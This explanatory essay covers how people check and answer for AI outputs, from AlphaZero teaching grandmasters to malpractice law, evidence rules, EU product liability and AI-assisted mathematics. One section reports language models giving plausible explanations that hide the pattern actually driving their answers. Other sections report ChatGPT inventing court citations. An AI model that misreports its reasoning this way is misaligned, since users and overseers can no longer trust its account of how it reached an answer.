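*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved puzzles based on three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody described the ideas to them in words. The published scores do not identify the players.

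| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempts the opponent to push a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, and White can later give up the queen and still come out ahead. The player who studied this idea solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

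Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and its results are encouraging but far from conclusive. Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves.

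A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard, since AlphaZero plays better than any person, but players can learn to recognise a type of move without understanding the reason for it. The researchers themselves had trouble saying what the puzzles for one idea had in common.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran a much larger experiment with a simpler idea. Their 1,155 participants chose routes through networks whose links added or subtracted points, and the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points. Only one of 600 people in all-human groups discovered it. Another 15 groups began with three machine players that had learned the strategy, and participants in each new generation could choose someone from the previous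 generation to copy. In nine of these groups, people were still using the strategy four generations later, and about 30% to 50% of participants in each generation could state it in words. However, the strategy fits in one sentence and anyone could see from the scores that it worked, so it was probably easier to pass on than most ideas that a system uses to diagnose cancer.

Donald Michie proposed in 1988 that the best learning systems should be able to teach. He called a system "ultra-strong" if people who learn from it do better than people who study only the data it learned from. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies this standard to scientific discovery. A system passes if the scientists it has taught can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. Another test, from *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*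 (2025), is whether a person can predict how the system will classify new examples.

Language models may not meet Michie's standard yet. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) had people learn a strategy for choosing informative tests on electrical circuits, then apply it to two related subjects. Some worked alone, some read explanations from a system built on language models, and some read short explanations by experts. According to the paper's full title, the models' explanations "do not yet suffice".

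### Whether an explanation validates an answer

A system's explanation can be plausible without describing how the system reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on a new question and justified it with a reasonable-sounding argument that did not mention the pattern. Separate explanation tools have a similar weakness. LIME, which Durán discusses, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single case. Its output might list sneezing and headache as the reasons a program diagnosed flu, but that explanation describes the simple model, which may work differently from the program. Schut and colleagues cite a proof that some methods of this kind can give wrong results.

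An accurate account of how a system works doesn't show that its answer is right, as the photo-sorting network illustrates. Successfully teaching people the system's method doesn't show it either. People could learn to sort the photos as the network does without learning anything about crime.

An explanation validates an answer if people can check the explanation independently. If a program reports a broken rib and marks the place on the scan, a radiologist can look there and judge whether the rib is broken, even if the program reached its answer some other way. A Lean proof is the extreme case, since it can establish a theorem even if the model guessed the theorem.

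Some correct answers have no explanation of this kind. With the diagnosis from 40 weak signs, for example, a doctor can confirm each sign but cannot judge the weight the program gave it. The doctor has to rely on how often the program has been right about similar patients, or order a biopsy.

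## What professionals owe when they rely on a system

A doctor who relies on a program's record may have to defend that decision in court if the patient is harmed, usually against a claim of negligence. The patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. Doctors plainly owe their patients this duty, so most disputes are about the breach and the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the circumstances.

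A professional who relies on a wrong answer has not necessarily breached their duty of care. Suppose a program finds nothing on a chest X-ray, the doctor sends the patient home, and the patient turns out to have pneumonia. A court would ask what a competent doctor would have done with the same information. This doctor has a good defence if researchers had tested the program on similar patients and nothing else suggested an infection. The defence is much weaker if the patient had a high fever, or if the patient was bedridden and nobody had tested the program on bedridden patients. Courts learn what competent doctors do from expert witnesses, who are usually doctors in the same field, so the standard of care tends to follow usual practice.

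### When the law favours usual practice

This causes a problem when a system is better than usual practice. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works through eight cases, which vary by whether the system recommends the usual treatment or an unusual one, whether its advice is right for this patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

| Treatment the system recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor probably liable? |
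|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Right | Follows it | Unharmed | No |
| Usual | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | Yes |
| Usual | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | No |
| Usual | Wrong | Rejects it | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual | Right | Follows it | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | No |
| Unusual | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | Yes |
| Unusual | Wrong | Rejects it | Unharmed | No |

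A doctor is probably liable only in two cases, both of which involve a departure from the usual treatment that harms the patient. A doctor who rejects a system's good advice to use an unusual treatment is probably not liable, even though the patient suffers for it.

Suppose a system recommends an unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the doctor always follows the advice, 20 patients are harmed and have a good legal claim. If the doctor always rejects it, 80 patients are harmed, but none has a good claim because they all received the usual treatment. Rejecting the advice therefore harms four times as many patients but is legally safer for the doctor. Price and colleagues concluded from this that the law encourages doctors to use AI only "as a confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*.

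The table is a prediction, since there was almost no case law on medical AI in 2019. It also simplifies the law. Many American courts accept a treatment that a respectable minority of doctors would choose, so an unusual treatment isn't always a breach.

Usual practice can also change. MedTech Dive reports that Price and colleagues expected AI to become part of the standard of care eventually. HealthExec quotes them as expecting courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice. The seventh case in the table would then change first and the sixth much later. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told MDedge that if most hospitals used AI to look for blood clots in the lung, a radiologist who missed one without using it could be at legal risk. Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 American and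 European surgeons, who generally did not yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, though many expected it to become so, according to Medical Economics (2025).

A court can find people negligent even when they followed the common practice of their profession or trade. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners supplied radios. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman under 40 for glaucoma, although eye doctors did not routinely test people that young. Rulings like this are rare in medicine. The glaucoma test was also cheap, harmless and reliable, which a program that sends healthy people for biopsies would not be. But a randomised trial that measured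 patient outcomes, such as MASAI, would give an expert witness a good reason to tell a court that following a program was reasonable.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor met the standard of care, and they may not reason as legal scholars do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended the usual treatment, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected it, although by the reasoning of Price and colleagues that doctor should have been safe from liability.

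Radiologists face a simpler version of the problem, because a program that flags a tumour is pointing out something a competent radiologist might be expected to see, not proposing an unusual treatment. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge a radiologist who misses it anyway. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The 1,334 participants (a figure from AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*) read versions that differed only in the information about AI.

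| What the participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, chest abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| AI found what the radiologist missed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

The radiologist's defence suffered considerably when the program had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, and it gained little when the program had missed it too. The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance.

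AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less severely when they also learned how often the program made mistakes. This is sensible, because if half of a program's alarms are false, a radiologist who dismisses one may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. A juror who knows only that the program was right this time will probably overestimate how obvious the abnormality was.

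A second study by Bernstein's group, published in 2026, tested whether the order in which a radiologist works affects how jurors assign liability. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without AI and then again with its result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

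The second reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The jurors apparently gave credit for effort. Effort is reasonable to consider in a negligence case, but rewarding it could lead hospitals to adopt a procedure because it looks careful. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first did not clearly make doctors more accurate. AJMC (2026) also notes that the study cannot predict real verdicts, and that two readings may not reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

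All of these experiments start with an injured patient, so they show how jurors treat missed disease but not false alarms. A radiologist who accepted every alarm would avoid the worst result in the table but would cause needless scans and biopsies for patients who seldom sue. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses from both sides, who might explain why a competent radiologist would dismiss the alarm.

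### A lawyer's duty to verify

Lawyers can check some AI outputs far more easily than doctors can. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a court decision exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* suggests that this case and others like it led the American Bar Association to issue Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The association's opinions are not binding, but most states base their rules for lawyers on its model rules.

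Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses an AI tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, lawyers must review the output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors.

For other work, checking the method can be enough. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, they don't necessarily have to read all the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 contracts and the lawyer finds no errors in a random sample of 300. The error rate is then probably below 1%, but up to 100 summaries could still be wrong. That may be good enough for estimating what a company owes its suppliers, but it would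 be a poor way to make sure that no contract lets a major customer leave when the company is sold.

Courts expect lawyers to check the citations they file. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had written the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed it without reading the result. The court held that whoever is responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

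That lawyer's ignorance of how ChatGPT works did not excuse him, and knowing would not have helped unless he had also looked up the cases. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council recommended in November 2026 that the rules require each document to name a legal professional who takes responsibility for it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). The council did not think these lawyers should have to declare their use of AI.

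### AI evidence without an expert witness

A court has to decide whether to admit an AI system's conclusion as evidence, often without being able to look up the right answer. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert witness to show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Testimony from an expert who uses an AI tool has to meet the same standard.

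The rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

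In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. The version it published for comment in August 2025 (reprinted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*) applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit such evidence without expert testimony on the system's reliability.

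The committee's revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead and takes a middle position. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

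Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been established. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. This is close to Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism. Under the note, the judge should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether it has been validated in circumstances like those of the case.

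The second question matters because a low error rate can mislead. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If the police compare a photograph of a robber with a million driving licences, they should expect about ten false matches. A match from that search is weak evidence unless something else connects the person to the robbery. The same match would be much stronger evidence if the police had already identified a suspect in some other way and compared the photograph only with that person.

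If a judge admits the evidence, the other side cannot cross-examine the program but can call its own expert or show that the program's outputs contradict each other. Consistency checks are therefore useful in court. The draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to move ahead, and the revised draft would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that, at that point, the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that specialists who advised the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's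 AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

Bellin instead proposes using hearsay law, which restricts evidence of what someone said outside court. The committee thinks hearsay rules probably do not apply, because their remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination.

Lawyers can already question expert witnesses about their use of AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer who served as 3M's expert witness in litigation over a fatal factory explosion in Houston. Partway through his deposition, he produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The opposing lawyer told the jury that AI had written 90% of the engineer's report. The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 30% of the fault to 3M, though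 it is unclear from the verdict how much the chat history influenced the jurors.

In a Connecticut case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered an expert's AI prompts to be disclosed as part of her methodology, but the order is on hold while another judge reviews it. The prompts can show whether an expert asked a neutral question, but not whether the answer was right.

### What an engineer's seal certifies

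An engineer who approves a bridge has a greater duty than one who only gives an opinion in court. In the United States, many building plans need the seal of a licensed professional engineer. By sealing a plan, the engineer certifies that they prepared it or were in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law for state licensing boards defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. The seal means that a competent person made or approved the engineering decisions and answers for them, but it does not guarantee that the structure will never fail.

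Engineers cannot pass this responsibility to someone else. In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The builders had replaced each long rod meant to hold up both walkways with two shorter ones, so the upper walkway's connections had to carry the lower walkway as well, which doubled the load on them. The engineers argued that the steel fabricator was responsible for designing the connections. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board* (1988), a Missouri appeals court upheld the discipline against the engineers and ruled that the engineer who sealed the plans could not delegate that responsibility.

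The National Society of Professional Engineers applies similar reasoning to AI. Its code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and control. In Case 24-02, its ethics board considered an engineer who had used AI drafting software and sealed the plans after only a cursory review. The client then found errors. The board accepted the use of the software but found the review inadequate.

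An engineer may therefore not seal a design that they have no independent way to check. But they do not need to know how the software found it. Suppose an AI system designs a steel floor, and one of its beams spans 8 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. For a beam resting on a support at each end, the greatest bending moment is

wL² / 8 = 10 × 8² / 8 = 80 kilonewton-metres,

where w is the load per metre and L is the span. If the system chose a beam that can withstand only 50, the engineer should reject it. For a more complicated frame, the engineer can check that the forces at the supports add up to the total load, analyse the frame with different software, and test a part of it. An unusual design can pass all of these checks even if no engineer would have thought of it.

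These checks still depend on the engineer choosing the right loads and considering every way the structure could fail. In 1978, the roof of an arena in Hartford, Connecticut, collapsed under snow a few hours after a basketball game. Its designers had relied on a computer analysis. During construction, the roof sagged about twice as far as the analysis predicted, but they trusted the analysis over this independent measurement.

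### What scientific authors answer for

Scientific journals do not accept AI systems as authors, mainly because someone must answer for a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. An AI system might do much of the first two, but it cannot take responsibility for accuracy, integrity and originality, so the committee says that researchers should not list it as an author. *Nature* and *Science* also exclude AI systems from authorship.

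Human authors have to disclose their use of AI and carefully review its output. Being accountable for the work means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity. An author who finds a serious error should correct or retract the paper, but an honest mistake is not misconduct.

An author does not have to check every part of a paper. In a large medical study, a surgeon may be unable to judge the statistics, and authorship rules allow for this by requiring authors to know which colleague is responsible for each part. An AI system cannot take that responsibility, so if it did the statistics, a human author has to answer for them. An author who cannot tell whether the analysis was suitable is in a poor position to do so.

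Researchers can publish results they don't fully understand, provided they are honest about the evidence. A biologist can publish a protein shape from AlphaFold as a prediction, with its confidence scores, and leave others to test it by experiment. Presenting the same shape as an experimental finding would be misleading. A mathematician can report that Lean has verified a theorem without claiming to follow the proof, but has to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

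### Checking the conclusion or checking the method

The four professions differ in how far someone can rely on a sound method without confirming the answer itself.

| Professional | What they have to check | When checking the method can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Whatever a competent doctor would check | Often, if the system suits the patient and nothing contradicts its answer |
| Lawyer filing in court | Every citation and argument | Not for citations, but sampling can be enough for some document review |
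| Engineer sealing a plan | That the design is safe and meets the code | Not without independent checks of the design |
| Scientific author | That the paper reports the work accurately and honestly | Often, if the paper describes the method and its limits |

Much of the difference comes from how hard checking is. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and an engineer can check a program's result with equations that do not depend on the program. A doctor may have no independent check except a biopsy. For this reason, medicine already relies heavily on checking the method rather than each result. Doctors could not repeat blood tests themselves, but they act on the results because the laboratory tests its machines against samples with known values. They are expected to notice if a result makes no sense for the patient, but not to confirm every potassium level.

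A duty to confirm each conclusion also limits what a better system can contribute. Engineers lose little from this, because their designs are usually easy to check, but a doctor who follows a diagnostic program only when they already agree with it gains no accuracy. If a program has done well when tested against patient outcomes, courts could instead ask whether the doctor used the tested version, on the kind of patient it was tested on, and looked for any decisive fact the program lacked. A doctor who did all this and followed a wrong answer would have a reasonable defence, even if they could not explain how the program reached it.

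## Liability of makers, operators and those who release results

When a doctor has a good defence, an injured patient has to seek compensation from the company that made the program or the clinic that ran it. With some systems there is no doctor to sue, because the program's answer takes effect without a professional reviewing it.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness that early treatment can often prevent. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), a program that looks for this damage without an eye doctor. Staff at a family practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the program's output is either a referral to a specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months.

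The evidence came from a trial that Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues published in 2018. They froze the software and tested it at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience of eye photography and received four hours of training. For the reference standard, graders at a separate reading centre examined wider photographs and three-dimensional scans of the same eyes, not the program's own photographs. They used a severity scale that earlier long-term studies had linked to later loss of sight.

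Of 819 patients with usable results, 198 had disease serious enough to refer. The program detected 173 of them (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 patients (89.5%). The 25 patients whose disease it missed got a result advising them to come back in a year. A practice that screened 1,000 similar patients could expect to miss about 30 cases. The FDA judged this acceptable, partly because many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist.

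The company accepts liability for the program's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff, Danny Tobey and Danton Char justified this in 2020 by arguing that a family doctor buys such a program because she cannot read retinal photographs herself, so it would be unfair to hold her liable for a misreading. The American Medical Association had adopted a similar policy in 2019, under which developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it.

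This acceptance covers only proper use within the FDA's authorisation, so it does not protect a practice that tests a child or uses an unapproved camera. The program also checks only for diabetic damage, so a patient whose photograph shows glaucoma cannot complain that it reported no diabetic disease. If the program refers a patient and the practice forgets to tell her, the practice is at fault. A patient may also still have to prove that the error caused her loss of sight, since a company can accept responsibility for mistakes in general and dispute a particular claim.

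### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The system checks a patient's prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excludes addictive painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. The state agreed to relax rules that would have required a licensed professional to make the decision.

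Doctronic is both maker and operator, which makes it simpler to decide whom to sue. Politico reported that the company had bought a malpractice policy covering its AI system, intended to hold the system to the same responsibility as a doctor. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to ask how often the system makes harmful mistakes.

The published evidence leaves this uncertain. Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that figure measures apparent accuracy on a different task from renewing prescriptions. The pilot's requirement that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine is a better safeguard. But even if they find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Many harmful renewals would also look reasonable to a doctor reading the same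 patient answers, for example if the patient had forgotten to mention a new drug.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability is a maker's legal duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product, usually without proof of fault. Lawyers disagreed about whether the European Union's 1985 rules covered software. Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business.

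A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be very hard with an opaque program whose records all belong to the maker, so the Directive helps claimants in two ways. Someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product is defective in any of these situations:

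- The maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
- Even after disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the maker's representative in Europe.

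Claims against a clinic that only uses the program fall under national negligence law, because the clinic is not the program's maker. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but dropped it in 2025.

### A claim worked through

Suppose a company starts selling an eye-screening program in Europe in 2027. Anna, who has diabetes, has her eyes photographed at her local practice. The program clears her, and ten months later she loses the sight in one eye.

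The Directive covers loss of sight, but the missed diagnosis alone does not prove a defect. The maker had stated that the program detects 87% of disease, so nobody was entitled to expect it to catch every case. Anna therefore obtains a report from a specialist who sees clear signs of disease in her original photographs. The report makes her claim plausible, and the court orders the maker to disclose its test results.

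The results the maker handed over show that the program detects only 60% of disease in photographs from the camera model Anna's practice uses, although the maker had listed that model as suitable. Anna now has a strong case that the program is defective. If the maker had refused to hand over the results, the court would have presumed a defect.

She still has to connect the defect with her blindness. Out of 100 patients with disease, a program that worked as advertised would have missed 13, whereas this one missed 40. If it missed the same 13 and another 27, the probability that Anna is one of the extra 27 is 27/40, or 67.5%. Treatment doesn't always work, however. If it would have saved her sight with a probability of 70%, the probability that the defect cost her her sight is

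0.675 × 0.7 ≈ 47%.

Under a "more likely than not" standard, she would narrowly lose. But under the Directive, once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Blindness is a typical result of untreated diabetic eye disease, so the maker would have to rebut the presumption, perhaps with the same 47%. The Directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, and courts in different countries may disagree on whether that figure is enough.

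The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult here because testing each camera separately would have revealed it. Another possible defence is that the program worked when it was new. This fails if the maker's own update caused the problem, since the maker remains responsible for updates under its control.

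Even if the practice contributed, perhaps by taking blurred photographs, the maker would still owe Anna full compensation, though it could try to recover part of it from the practice. The maker also could not rely on a contract limiting its liability to approved uses, because courts also consider uses it could reasonably have foreseen. European law therefore protects patients more on this point than the liability that IDx-DR's maker voluntarily accepted.

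### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It treats many diagnostic programs as high-risk, and Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

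The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight has to suit the system's risk and autonomy, so an eye-screening program could comply through monitoring and audits. The rules are stricter for remote facial recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, or, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until the rules apply, a claimant like Anna can't use a breach of the oversight duties to obtain a presumption of defect, although she can still use a breach of medical-device law.

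A person can have the authority to override a system without knowing when they should, so a hospital could satisfy Article 26 with a well-trained reviewer whose overrides make the results worse.

### Whether anyone is to blame

A court can order a maker to pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody deserves blame for what some machines do. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. A machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour, so neither its programmer nor its operator can fully foresee or control it. Holding them responsible would therefore be unjust, but the machine cannot take responsibility either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to live with it or give up such machines, and he considered giving them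 up unrealistic.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human operators may take the blame for failures they could do little to control. She calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. Investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a job that people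 do badly, watching a system that nearly always works. A radiologist who must approve hundreds of AI readings a day is in a similar position.

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility takes more than one form. Even if nobody deserves punishment for an accident, people can demand that the company explain its decisions and change them. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) go further and argue that no blame is left without someone to bear it. If a maker releases a machine with an unacceptable risk that it knew or should have known about, it is to blame for taking that risk. If the risk was acceptable and the maker took proper precautions, nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame for a rare side effect of a good drug.

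This reply works well for the eye-screening program. Its makers could not know which patients it would miss, but they knew it would miss about one in eight of those with disease, and they can be held responsible for releasing it at that rate. The reply works less well when nobody knows the error rate, as with a system that may be better than every available reference standard. Its makers can still be held responsible for how thoroughly they looked for errors, but people may reasonably disagree about how much evidence was enough.

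### The medallists' statement

None of this law helps a mathematician who loses six months to a faulty proof. The Directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, and it does not treat information as a product. People who release scientific results are accountable mainly to other scientists.

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They described solving problems as a means to "conceptual understanding and insight" and said that AI companies had lost sight of this, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They complained that solutions often appear "in a rush, leaving no time for a proper writeup", for isolating new methods or for citing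 earlier work, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They added that an AI system's ideas depend on mathematicians who are willing to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject.

Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September. The International Mathematical Union had already backed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls for action on similar problems.

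Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that ideas of proof and understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and he thinks it may also take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's work. He may well be right about understanding in the long run, but that leaves the complaint about haste unanswered, since a company can wait a few weeks to add citations however much the idea of proof changes.

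### OpenAI's mathematics advisers

OpenAI said on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems and that outside mathematicians would help it decide how to share the results. OpenAI had approached several people about an advisory board, but they chose to form an independent group, AGMAI, with support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members are unpaid and publish their recommendations, which any AI company may request. They include Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' statement, and Timothy Gowers, who explained on his blog why he did not.

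The group advises on reviewing and releasing results, but not on how fast OpenAI pursues them. It has no power over any company and states that each company remains responsible for its own decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, accepts that the companies can ignore the advice and will try to use it in their publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain later if they had refused to explain how to do better. Jerome Buzzi replied in a comment on the post that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had cared about them.

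The group had some influence on OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group had asked for details of the model, its instructions and its computing time, and for formal proofs where possible. OpenAI supplied estimates of computing power, the number of problems attempted, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and many Lean proofs. It did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

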